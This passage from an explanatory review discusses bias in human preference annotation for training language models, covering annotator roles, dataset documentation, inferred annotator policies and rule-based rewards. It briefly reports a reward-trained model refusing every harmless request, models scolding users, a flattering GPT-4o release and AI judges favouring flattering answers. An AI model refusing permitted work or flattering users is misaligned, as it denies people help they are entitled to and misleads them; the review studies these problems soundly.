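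Coyne describes three failures that come from confusing the roles. One is self-defeat, where parts of the process work against each other. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of people in the joke example take offence, but first screens annotators for agreement with the designers. If the screening removes 50 of the 70 who take offence and none of the 30 who don't, only 20 of the remaining 50 take offence. The measured share falls from 70 to 40 percent, and the majority now agrees with the designers.

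Coyne finds minor cases of self-defeat in both 2022 papers, but the examples are debatable. OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, a question Coyne thinks belongs to the evidence role. But the researchers wanted annotators who were sensitive to different groups' preferences, so this could be the permissible mixture in which designers want to follow other people's views. Coyne also argues that Anthropic diluted its crowdworkers' independent judgment by discussing hard cases with them on Slack, but Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to check that pay was fair and let workers report problems.

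Fragmentation happens when unclear instructions leave annotators to choose their own role. Suppose 100 annotators are asked whether a joke is offensive. Forty guess at company policy, and 10 percent of them say yes. Another 40 give their own reaction, and 60 percent of them say yes. The last 20 estimate what most people would think, and 80 percent of them say yes. Overall, 44 percent say yes, which doesn't measure any of the three things the annotators were judging.

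Coyne's example is OpenAI's instruction to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The full guide was more specific, with definitions and rules for trade-offs. But for borderline cases, OpenAI told annotators to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which invited them to use their own taste. Fragmentation may be common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that most disagreements in the preference datasets it studied came from causes such as underspecified tasks or differences in response style, rather than simple noise.

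Misattribution means publicly misdescribing the process. For example, a company might say that the public chose its model's values when its own staff picked the annotators and overruled them. Coyne considers this particularly serious because the company appears to share responsibility for harm while keeping control. Kazeev and Phan similarly object to the phrase "aligned to aggregate preference", which in practice means aligned to whichever preferences the developer happened to sample with its annotation budget.

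### A different role for each question

Coyne's main recommendation is to split annotation into separate questions and choose a role for each. The role then determines which leanings count as faults:

| Question | Recommended role | A leaning that would be a fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Style: should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence about customers' tastes | Annotators reward warmth when the guide asks for neutrality |
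| Political controversy: should it say who won the 2020 US election, or decline? | Authority | The panel has too many supporters of one party |
| Offensiveness: should it repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about the community's views | The sample leaves out people who are easily offended |
| Factual accuracy: is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about facts | Annotators trust the more confident answer |

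The painkiller example needs at least two of these roles. Pharmacists can supply evidence about the chance of harm, but either the company or a representative panel has to set the risk threshold. Annotators who are more cautious than the company are at fault only if the company sets the threshold.

Splitting the work costs more, and Coyne accepts that at some point the cost would outweigh the benefit. Developers already split some of the work. Anthropic, for example, collected helpfulness and harmlessness judgments separately. Even "helpfulness" combines judgments of correctness, coherence and length.

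The election example is the least convincing. Coyne accepts that who won is a fact, but thinks the public should have a say in whether the model states it. A panel could reasonably decide whether a model discusses elections at all. But if the panel could also make the model avoid inconvenient facts, the authority role would undermine factual accuracy, which Coyne assigns to people with knowledge.

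### Can a contractor hold authority?

One objection to the authority role is that annotators work for the company, which pays them, instructs them and can dismiss them. Coyne replies that an organisation can create a body that has power over it, as a government does when it sets up an independent agency.

Annotators can be paid and instructed and still be independent, as jurors are. But a court can't dismiss jurors for a verdict it dislikes, and an agency is hardly independent if the government can sack its members over their decisions. OpenAI's 2022 contractors had to agree with the researchers to get the job. Even without such a test, contractors have a reason to guess what the company wants. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) argues that paid raters from any culture will lean towards the values they expect their mostly Western employers to hold. That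 would also make their ratings worse evidence of what their own communities think.

A practical test is what happens when the panel and the company disagree. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale for this:

- **Level 0:** the company decides alone.
- **Level 1:** a public process informs the company's decision.
- **Level 2:** the public decision takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance.
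- **Level 3:** the decision is binding.
- **Level 4:** certain events, such as the planned release of a new model, automatically trigger a binding process.
- **Level 5:** the public system also controls when and how such processes happen.

Coyne's authority role fits level 3 best, and ordinary annotation falls far short of that level. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and evaluate principles for a model. Anthropic used the principles, slightly edited, to train a research model, and used one of the principles for a deployed model. Ovadya and colleagues classify this as level 1, informing development. Even jury learning, which Coyne cites as an example of the authority role, lets the developer choose whose judgments count and in what proportion.

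Steingrüber and Baum argue that RLHF is a technique for putting norms into a model, not for deciding what the norms should be. Either experts or the public could make that decision first. For example, a public panel could write the rule on offensive jokes, and contractors would extend the panel's judgment instead of the designers'. A contractor would be at fault for ignoring the rule, but not for applying it against the designers' wishes. This seems more workable than giving authority to thousands of contractors.

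The case for involving the public is that nobody can prove which norms are correct, so a company can't justify imposing its own by saying they are correct. Giving the people affected a say might justify the norms instead. But Steingrüber and Baum think supporters of this view still have to show that a chatbot's norms coerce its users, and that a vote would make the coercion legitimate. Kazeev and Phan add that a legitimate process can produce bad norms, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination.

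### Who settles conflicts between questions

Separate answers still have to be combined into one training signal. If the retirement joke scores 0.6 for humour and −0.5 for offence, its total is 0.1 when the two count equally and −0.15 when offence counts one and a half times as much.

Under ordinary annotation, annotators settle these conflicts whenever they pick an answer. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, had GPT-4o decide which of two answers better followed each of 21 principles, using pairs from two public safety datasets. The principles conflicted in about 15 to 20 percent of pairs. The researchers compare annotators to judges, who also have to weigh principles against each other. But legal precedents develop case by case, which leaves time for review and correction. An annotator's label records no reasons, and training can spread its effect across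 millions of conversations.

When all the applicable principles favoured the same answer, annotators still chose the other one 28.9 percent of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4 percent in the other dataset. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, and *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes them as misreading or ignoring the principles. That is too harsh on Anthropic's crowdworkers, because Buyl and colleagues took the 21 principles from a later project. The crowdworkers were following their own ideas of harm, as Anthropic had asked. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some of the pairs.

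Coyne leaves the choice of weights open, but notes that any single reward signal already contains them and suggests applying the three roles again to choose them. Designers could set the weights themselves, find out what weights the community favours, or let a representative panel decide. Somebody still has to choose among these options, and for now that is usually the developer. OpenAI's researchers made the choice in 2022 by prioritising helpfulness in training, explaining that doing otherwise would require difficult design decisions, which they left to future work.

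## Making bias explicit: written records and rules inferred from the labels

Outsiders know that OpenAI put helpfulness first in 2022 because its researchers wrote it down. Developers can also record who the annotators were, which question they answered, and which answers they could choose from. Without such a record, researchers can try to infer from the labels which rules the annotators seem to have followed.

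### Records written when the data is collected

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed that every language dataset come with a description of the people who produced it. Papers at the time usually described annotators only as experts or crowdworkers. Surveys of two conferences also found that between 33 and 81 percent of papers didn't name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

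A data statement explains why the texts were chosen, identifies the variety of language they use, and gives details of the speakers and annotators, such as age, gender, ethnicity, native language and relevant training. It also describes the people who wrote the annotation guidelines, which matters most when annotators are meant to apply the designers' judgment. The full version accompanies the dataset, and each later paper that uses the data includes a summary of 60 to 100 words. When a detail is unknown, the statement should make that clear.

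Bender and Friedman don't expect any of this to remove bias. They assume that language data will always contain some, and that any system can go wrong when people use it in a setting it wasn't designed for. The statement helps readers predict where that might happen.

Documentation for a preference dataset also needs to cover the wording of the question and the working conditions, because the labels depend on both. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) provides 25 questions for developers to answer about the task, the annotators, the platform, the analysis and the release. The questions cover the precise instructions, the pay, any patterns of disagreement, how individual responses became final labels, and whether annotators can later withdraw their data.

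Two of the questions are whether some perspectives should be privileged and whether others would be harmful to include. A developer can't answer these without stating a standard. In the paper's example, an imaginary team wants to label 20,000 tweets for toxicity. It recruits people who have experienced online harassment, tests them on a few tweets it considers unmistakably toxic, and rejects anyone who doesn't flag those tweets. The team writes down that its annotators may call more tweets toxic than other people would. Someone who wanted a survey of public opinion could see at once from this record that the dataset is unsuitable.

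*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) adds 12 questions about errors of judgment, adapted from a checklist for business decisions. One question is whether annotators can see what other people chose, and another is whether the first item they judge could become a reference point for the rest. The checklist is most useful before data collection, while developers can still change the annotation form.

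The researchers tried it on their own task, in which crowdworkers judged whether search results supported or opposed a position, such as that zoos should exist. In a pilot, workers' labels correlated with their own opinions (0.27), and their first label correlated with the average of their later ones (0.31). Agreement between workers was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21. After the researchers redesigned the task, both correlations almost disappeared and alpha rose to 0.79.

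However, the redesign also dropped ambiguous search results and admitted only workers with better records, so it isn't clear how much the checklist contributed. Dropping ambiguous items would be a bad remedy for preference data, because annotators' values matter most in those cases.

### A specimen record

The following record, for an invented dataset, combines these proposals with the sources of bias described earlier.

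| Item | Record |
| --- | --- |
| Contents | 6,000 pairs of answers to questions about common medicines, in English |
| Annotators | 240 adults in the UK, matched to the population by age and gender. 31 have worked in healthcare. Each judged 125 pairs. |
| Role | Evidence about what UK adults prefer. Annotators don't represent the designers or medical experts. |
| Pay | £16 an hour for all time worked, with no target time. Nobody lost pay for disagreeing with others. |
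| Exact question | "Which answer would you rather receive if you had asked this?" Options: A, B, equally good, can't judge. Random order. |
| Source of candidate responses | One model wrote four answers in a single output, under an instruction to vary how cautious they were. The form showed two, drawn at random. |
| Annotation policy | Two pages, attached. Annotators saw two pharmacists' estimate of the chance of harm and a reminder that refusals can also do harm. Three employees in London wrote the policy. |
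| Disagreement | Five annotators per pair, with every vote released. They were unanimous on 29% of pairs. Annotators over 60 chose the more cautious answer 58% of the time, and others 47%. On repeated pairs, 82% of choices stayed the same. |
| Intended use | Training a general assistant for adults in the UK. Unsuitable for products for children, or for deciding whether a dose is correct. |
| Not known | Annotators' religion and ethnicity, and what other material they had labelled that day |

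The record lets a critic object that two pharmacists are too few, or that the developer should have asked which answer people would want a relative to receive, because the critic could not learn either fact from the 30,000 votes alone.

### What developers publish and what EU law requires

Public datasets usually come with much less. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the preference data available to researchers typically consists of prompts, candidate responses and choices, often with timestamps and sometimes with annotator identifiers. It usually omits workload, breaks, time on task and what annotators had seen before. Oesterling and colleagues note that two popular safety datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, provide safe or unsafe labels without detailed guidelines. DICES and Community Alignment record more about their annotators. For commercial models, the public mainly has brief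 company statements and leaks.

The information a dataset records determines which biases outsiders can find. For example, Siththaranjan and colleagues could study the pooling of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments because Anthropic's HH data records which kind each judgment is.

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of systems it classes as high-risk to keep better records. Under Article 10, they must state their assumptions, examine their data for possible biases, and manage how they collect, annotate and otherwise prepare it. Their technical documentation for regulators must also describe labelling procedures.

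These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has delayed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review, while the duties will apply to AI built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

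A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because its developer trained it on human preferences, so Article 10 won't cover much of the data discussed here. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but it doesn't require them to say who the annotators were or what question they answered.

The Omnibus also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, as Orrick notes. This may make it easier for a developer to check, for instance, whether annotators' ethnicity affects their labels.

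### Inferring each annotator's rules

Even a complete record describes the rules annotators received, which may differ from the ones they followed. Asking them to explain every choice is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues therefore developed Annotator Policy Models at Apple, which infer each annotator's rules from labels alone. The method has four steps:

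1. GPT-4o reads the texts in BeaverTails and lists words and phrases relevant to safety. The researchers remove near-duplicates and group the rest, for example merging "bullets" and "gunpowder" into "ammunition". This leaves 483 concepts.
2. Software marks each concept as present (1) or absent (0) in each text, by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. On average, about ten concepts are present.
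3. For each annotator, the researchers fit a simple model that predicts "safe" or "unsafe" from these ones and zeros.
4. They compare the models. A concept that counts for one annotator but not for another shows where the two may differ.

The simple model takes one of two forms. One is a formula:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …)))

Each c is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if not, each w is the weight this annotator seems to give the concept, and b sets the chance of an "unsafe" label when no concept is present. Suppose b is −3, and the concepts "painkiller" and "exact dose" each have a weight of 2. The annotator then has a 5 percent chance of calling a text unsafe if it has neither concept, 27 percent if it has one, and 73 percent if it has both. The other form is a list of rules, such as "unsafe if the text mentions a painkiller and an exact dose, or if it mentions ammunition".

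The researchers don't allow negative weights, because they think a text is unsafe for what it contains, not because it fails to mention food or travel. This makes the rules easy to read but excludes some sensible policies. For example, an annotator might accept an answer that gives a dose as long as it also recommends checking with a pharmacist. The method can't represent this rule unless somebody adds a concept for a dose given without that advice.

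The researchers first tested the method on five language models acting as annotators. Its accuracy in predicting their labels ranged from 71 to 83 percent on part of BeaverTails, where it reached 80 percent for three annotators, and from 74 to 80 percent on WildGuardMix. The paper's headline claim of over 80 percent accuracy therefore holds only for some of the annotators. On WildGuardMix, the rule lists also caught only 48 to 62 percent of the texts that the annotators had called unsafe, so a developer reading the rules would miss the reasons for many of the annotators' objections.

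The method did recover large differences that the researchers had planted. They instructed one copy of GPT-4o, "Alice", to treat weapons as safe, and another, "Bob", to treat drugs as safe. The concepts that mattered only for Alice were all about drugs, and those that mattered only for Bob were all about weapons.

In a harder test, GPT-4o edited texts to remove the features that supposedly made an annotator call them unsafe. Many of the labels changed to safe, and the researchers conclude that the method finds causes rather than just correlates. The changed labels are better evidence of causation than predictive accuracy is, but an edit can remove more than the listed features, so a changed label doesn't prove that those features were responsible. Sometimes GPT-4o only added a disclaimer. The paper doesn't report this test with human annotators.

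### What the inferred rules showed about DICES

For the DICES conversations, the researchers built a separate list of concepts that distinguishes the user's words from the chatbot's, with entries such as "model: asks a follow-up question". They then looked for rules that appeared in an annotator's model but not in one fitted to the experts' labels.

Oesterling and colleagues classify judging the user's words instead of the reply as a misreading of the instructions, which clearer instructions might prevent. They treat objections to replies that change the subject or ask a follow-up question as signs of an ambiguous policy. They think these objections have some merit, since a follow-up question can prolong a harmful conversation. The developer has to decide whether such replies are acceptable and write the decision down.

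To look for differences in values, they fitted rules to the majority label in each demographic group. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature, then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. The rule unique to Millennials combined three features that plausibly describe what bothered them: a false claim presented as fact, a kind and empathetic chatbot, and a change of subject.

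The rule for the chatbot that suggested tea for a cough is less convincing. The researchers describe the case as possible medical advice, but the rule combined false claims, "manipulative or coordinated misinformation", a user discussing a possible action, and a chatbot refusing to comply, none of which is about medicine. The rule may have picked out the right conversation by accident, with the researchers supplying the reason when they read it. Deciding whether a text contains manipulation also requires interpretation, which the method is supposed to keep out of its concepts.

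To check the group rules more systematically, the researchers took all the conversations that one group called unsafe and another called safe, and measured the share caught only by the first group's unique rules. If there were 40 such conversations and the unique rules caught 12, the score would be 0.3. They found that the rules helped explain disagreements between groups. But the check seems to use the same 350 conversations as the fitting, which would make the rules appear to explain more than they do. The analysis also used all 123 annotators, apparently including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had dropped for careless work, so some of the individual "policies" may describe inattention.

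The method is therefore better at showing what annotators disagree about than why they disagree. Oesterling and colleagues accept this, and say that researchers would have to ask the annotators whether the cause is values, estimates of risk or experience. They also haven't tested whether rewriting a policy in response to these findings improves agreement or changes a model.

### Extracting principles from a whole dataset

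Most preference data has too few labels per annotator to infer rules for each one, or no annotator identifiers at all, so researchers have to look for rules in the dataset as a whole. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses constitutional AI by starting with the choices and looking for written principles that would lead a language model to reproduce them.

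A language model is given a pair of answers and the annotator's choice, and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method merges similar suggestions, then uses a language model to apply each principle to every pair. It keeps the principles that predict more choices correctly than incorrectly and apply to at least a tenth of the data.

In one test, researchers reversed all the labels in samples from AlpacaEval, a dataset of general preferences, so that the "preferred" answer was the one most annotators had rejected. GPT-4o on its own agreed with 27 percent of the reversed labels. When given principles inferred from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66 percent of labels it hadn't seen. The principles therefore contained information about the data, but they left about a third of the choices unexplained.

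*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) starts from the answers rather than from suggested reasons. For each pair of answers, the researchers convert both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to any given pair. A language model reads examples of each feature and names it, for instance "uses emojis". A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant.

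This procedure separates what a dataset can measure from what its annotators prefer. The first two steps don't use the labels, so a developer can run them before paying anyone to annotate. They support the earlier finding about candidate responses. In PRISM, answers differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to discuss a topic, while those in Community Alignment differed more in content and values.

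The features predict choices moderately well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.67 on average, compared with 0.77 for a reward model that nobody can read. The two methods found these preferences in real data, where points are changes in the percentage of comparisons an answer would win:

| Dataset | Inverse Constitutional AI | *What's In My Human Feedback?* |
| --- | --- | --- |
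| LMArena | Long answers; less neutrality | Headings, lists and bold text (+19 points); refusals (−31) |
| PRISM | Long answers; numbered lists; neutrality | Neutral, formal tone (+9); declining to give an opinion (−14) |
| AlpacaEval | Long answers; numbered lists | – |
| Community Alignment | – | Practical steps (+17); environmental sustainability (−34) |
| Anthropic HH | – | Uncertain or evasive answers (−14); helping with violent or illegal requests (−14) |

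Some of the biases that Findeis and colleagues found on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where visitors compare answers from different models, are weak. The principle of choosing an "overly lengthy" answer matched the annotators' preference about 57 percent of the time on LMArena and about as often on PRISM. The preference for numbered lists was stronger, at 73 percent on AlpacaEval and 72 percent on PRISM, but it applied to fewer pairs of answers.

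Both methods found that PRISM's annotators liked neutrality, which makes that result more credible. Movva and colleagues report that their method finds over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, including LMArena users' dislike of refusals, which the latter missed.

That dislike matters because in many of the pairs, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other complied, and visitors mostly chose the one that complied. Anthropic's annotators tended to prefer refusals on similar requests, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains a model on opposing standards, perhaps without knowing it.

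Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena comparisons where this feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the relabeled data. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. Its performance on other skills didn't measurably decline. Applying the same correction to LMArena's rankings changed the scores of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points.

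In making the correction, the researchers replaced the visitors' standard with their own, but they did so openly. The paper identifies the feature, gives the number of reversed labels, and shows the effect. Someone who thinks adults should get whatever they ask for can object to this specific change, which is much harder when a developer filters its data without disclosing it.

### Correlates and reasons

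An inferred rule may predict annotators' choices without being the reason for them. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability did 34 points worse, yet three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked.

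Suppose that 90 percent of the answers mentioning sustainability do so irrelevantly and win 20 percent of their comparisons, while the other 10 percent mention it relevantly and win half of theirs. Together, these answers win 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 23 percent, of their comparisons. Annotators would appear to strongly dislike sustainability, even though they only dislike irrelevant mentions of it.

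A reward model could make the same mistake and learn to mark down sustainability even when the user asks about it, because it can learn features that correlate with people's choices without causing them. Correlates are therefore useful warnings about what a model may learn, even when they explain poorly what annotators think.

Some inferred features match the reasons people give, though many of those reasons match none of the features. Part of Community Alignment includes annotators' own explanations, which the method did not use. A language model classified 60 percent of these explanations as matching at least one feature present in the pair, compared with 33 percent for the same number of features that weren't present.

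Findeis and colleagues warn that several sets of principles may fit the same choices equally well, and that someone could pick one to support a prejudice. In PRISM, they examined a group from one region with an unusual preference for the model Mistral-7B, and found that "conciseness" explained it. But this finding came from 30 comparisons, with none held back for testing, so it would be irresponsible to conclude anything from it about how people from that region think.

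Even an annotator's real reason may reflect a bias, since choices alone can't separate values from biases, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

### Annotators' privacy

A record that explains more about the labels may also reveal more about the annotators. Suppose the specimen dataset published every annotator's gender (two categories), age (five), region (four) and education (three). That makes 120 combinations for 240 people. Even if each person were equally likely to fall into any combination, about 32 of them would be the only person in theirs. A colleague who knew that one of them had taken part could look up that person's opinion on every answer.

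Bender and Friedman suggest asking annotators' permission and publishing ranges instead of exact values. Researchers can also publish results for groups and keep individual profiles private. Cui and colleagues give a simple measure, the difference between a group's average label and everyone's. For the DICES conversation about "the lynching tree", in a pool with equal numbers of Black and White annotators, the average would be 70 for Black annotators and 53 for everyone, a gap of 17 points. But group averages hide differences between combinations of traits, such as race and gender together, and Homan and colleagues found such differences in DICES.

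Inferring rules from labels can also expose views that annotators never chose to disclose. An Annotator Policy Model could show that someone is unusually sensitive to insults about religion. A company could use that finding to improve its policy, or to stop hiring people who object to things it wants to allow. Annotators have little protection against this. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94 percent of crowdworkers had had work rejected or had gone unpaid, and they note that workers often try to guess what the client wants. Annotators who know that their choices are being profiled have even more reason to do so.

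Researchers need records of annotators' breaks, workload and exposure to distressing material to test whether strain affects preferences, but the same records would let an employer monitor its workers more closely.

### Does documentation change what developers do?

A developer can fill in every line of a record without changing anything. There is little evidence on how often this happens, and none of the work on documentation described here compares projects that had to keep a record with similar projects that didn't.

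Draws and colleagues offer indirect evidence that people seldom consider these biases unprompted. They reviewed 27 studies from a crowdsourcing conference between 2018 and 2020 and found that only eight discussed cognitive biases even in part. They also counted every bias that seemed reasonably possible given each study's design, and found that eye-catching but irrelevant information could have influenced workers in 25 of the 27.

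Publishing a template doesn't ensure that people use it. Bender and Friedman, who created data statements, later worked with McMillan-Major on *Data statements from technical concept to community practice*, which aimed to encourage people to use the template as well as to improve it.

Identifying a bias also doesn't help if the people who know about it prefer not to act. OpenAI launched its flattering version of GPT-4o despite some expert testers' doubts. The LMArena correction is the best evidence that identifying a bias can improve a model, but in that case the people who found the problem could also change the labels. Outside researchers usually can't change the labels for a commercial model. They can only publish their findings, and they need the data to do so.

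A large developer could test the value of documentation fairly cheaply by requiring teams on a random half of its annotation projects to write a record before collecting labels. It could then compare how often teams in each half changed the question, the pay or the recruitment before the first annotator started work.

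## Controlling the bias: written rules, better questions and models that keep disagreement

A developer who has identified a bias can write rules that settle the matter before anyone judges an answer, change the question they ask annotators, or change how the reward model learns from the annotators' choices. Each option removes some bias but gives somebody else's judgment more influence.

### Rules and an AI grader

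When OpenAI had annotators rank answers to users who mentioned self-harm, some annotators favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) uses this case to show what happens when instructions leave too much to annotators' own assumptions. Vague instructions can also make a model too cautious or lead it to scold users.

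Another failure came from a gap in the annotators' guide more than from anyone's values. The first model the researchers trained on annotators' safety rankings refused every harmless request in their evaluation set. The guide told annotators to collect varied answers to each prompt, but it didn't say how often a harmless prompt should come with a refusal as a bad example. Only a third of the harmless prompts had one, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Safety rankings made up only 1 percent of the reward model's training data, but they were enough to cause the failure. The researchers fixed the data by adding refusals to harmless prompts as examples of poor answers.

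Rule-based rewards take most of these judgments away from annotators. The developer writes a policy on which requests to refuse and in what manner, then breaks it down into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward is

total = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

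where each φ is one of these probabilities and each w is its weight. The helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model, trained on people's preferences about harmless requests. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write an ideal answer, some flawed ones and an unacceptable one to each prompt. They then adjusted w until the totals put the answers in the order the policy required.

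Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and the policy calls for a short, polite refusal. With invented weights of +2 for refusing, −1.5 for judgmental language and −2 for complying, the totals are:

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Judgmental | Complies | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives instructions | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refuses with a lecture | 1.0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.65 |
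| Refuses politely | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.65 |

The helpfulness score alone would have put the instructions first and the polite refusal last.

The researchers compared three models, and members of the team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Answers free of unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
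| With annotators' safety rankings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it weights safety and helpfulness equally. By this measure, the model trained on annotators' safety rankings did worse than the one trained without safety data, even though it never gave an unsafe answer. The rule-based model had 12.3 points fewer wrongful refusals than the model trained on rankings, but 2.7 points more unsafe answers. Anyone who considers a point of unsafe answers more than about four and a half times as bad as a point of wrongful refusals should therefore prefer the model trained on rankings.

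The judges knew OpenAI's policy well, so this test mainly measures how closely each model followed that policy. The rules helped less in two tests scored by software. The rule-based model answered 99.5 percent of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, compared with 95.5 percent for the model trained on annotators' rankings. It gave safe answers to 96.0 percent of unsafe requests from real conversations, compared with 99.8 percent for the model trained on rankings.

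The method needs few human labels. The researchers labelled 518 answers themselves, and they can change the policy by rewriting a rule instead of collecting new rankings. But they had to revise the grader's instructions repeatedly, and they needed a large model as the grader. The largest model they tried judged 94 percent of the statements correctly, compared with 75 percent for the next largest. The method also suits refusals better than something like essay quality, which is hard to break down into yes-or-no statements.

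The hotline error could easily persist after the switch to rules. If the people who write the policy live in the US and require "the suicide hotline number", the grader will reward the American number everywhere, and more consistently than annotators did. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already agreed on a policy, and treat how to reach that agreement as outside the paper's scope.

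The grader may add its own bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges chose flattering answers far more often than people did. Narrow statements leave less room for this bias than an instruction to pick the "less harmful" answer. Mu and colleagues criticise earlier work on constitutional AI for using that kind of instruction.

Companies have since published much broader rules. OpenAI released the first version of its *Model Spec* in May 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, much of which explains the reasons for its guidance. Unlike most annotation guides, these documents are open for outsiders to read and criticise, but the companies still decide what goes in them.

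### Asking what other people would say

Developers can instead leave the judgment with annotators but change the question, for example by asking each annotator to predict other people's answers. Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024) tested this in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation* with 810 Democrats and 780 Republicans in the US. Participants read short statements on topics such as abortion and the minimum wage, and used a slider from 0 to 1 to rate whether each one counted as an argument under a given definition. The definition didn't require agreeing with the statement, but Democrats still rated Democratic arguments higher, and Republican arguments lower, than Republicans did.

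Participants then gave a range for the average score they expected from the whole group, which was half Democrats and half Republicans. In the larger of two experiments, the gap between the parties' median scores fell from 0.15 to 0.02 for Democratic arguments and from 0.14 to 0.01 for Republican ones. Paying people for accurate predictions made no notable difference.

Part of this new agreement arose because both parties underestimated how people would score the Democratic arguments. People's own scores for these arguments averaged about 0.67, but the predictions averaged only 0.59 among Democrats and 0.56 among Republicans. The second experiment, which asked about each party separately, suggests that this happened because people exaggerated how firmly Republicans would reject the arguments. A developer who checked only the gap between the parties would miss this shared error and think the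 bias had almost gone.

Such a lean is a systematic bias, whereas errors in people's own scores are mostly noise if the sample is balanced. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.35 around the true average, while predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.15 around a value that is 0.07 too low. The typical error with n annotators is

- own scores: 0.35 / √n
- predictions: √(0.07² + 0.15² / n)

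With five annotators, the error is 0.16 for annotators' own scores and 0.10 for their predictions. With 50, it is 0.05 for own scores and 0.07 for predictions, so own scores are more accurate. In the real data, predictions were more accurate with fewer than 19 annotators per item, which matters in practice because most projects have between one and five. When all the annotators came from one party, predictions remained more accurate up to about 40 annotators.

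The researchers analysed only four statements in detail, chose them because a pilot study had found a party difference, and didn't train a model on the results. Still, the method looks promising for a developer who wants to estimate a population's views but can afford only a few annotators.

Asking annotators what most people would say is a poor way to discover what upsets a small group, because members of that group will also report what they expect the majority to say. In the image ratings described earlier, asking about harm to others halved the difference between Black and White annotators. The method replaces annotators' own leanings with their stereotypes of other people, and the developer must know in advance which groups to name.

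### Stating the context first

An annotator who doesn't know whether a child or a physics student asked why the sky is blue has to guess which answer is better. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues propose settling the context before comparing the answers.

Let Δ(c) be the true difference in value between two answers in context c, and Δ̂(c) the reward model's estimate of it. If the true context is c and the developer assumes ĉ, then

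error ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first term is the error the model would make even with the right context. The second is the error that assuming the wrong context can add. In the painkiller example, suppose that giving the dose is worth 2 points more than a referral if the user is a pharmacist, and 1 point less if she is a worried parent. The reward model estimates these differences as +1.8 and −0.8. For a pharmacist, the error is 0.2 if the developer states the right context, but up to 0.2 + 2.6 = 2.8 if the developer assumes she is a parent.

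This only helps if reward models use the context. To test whether they do, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in pairs. The two examples in a pair have the same two answers, but their contexts reverse which one is preferred, so a model that ignores the context can do no better than guess. A small reward model based on Mistral 7B chose correctly 87 percent of the time when the context was a one-line criterion, and 75 percent when it described the user's situation. Further training on such examples raised these figures to 98.5 and 96 percent.

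Models sometimes ignored the context. When the researchers said they wanted bad answers, a model that followed the instruction would hardly ever have agreed with people's original choices. But a small Llama 3 model agreed with them on 70 percent of pairs from Chatbot Arena, and even the specially trained model agreed on 52 percent.

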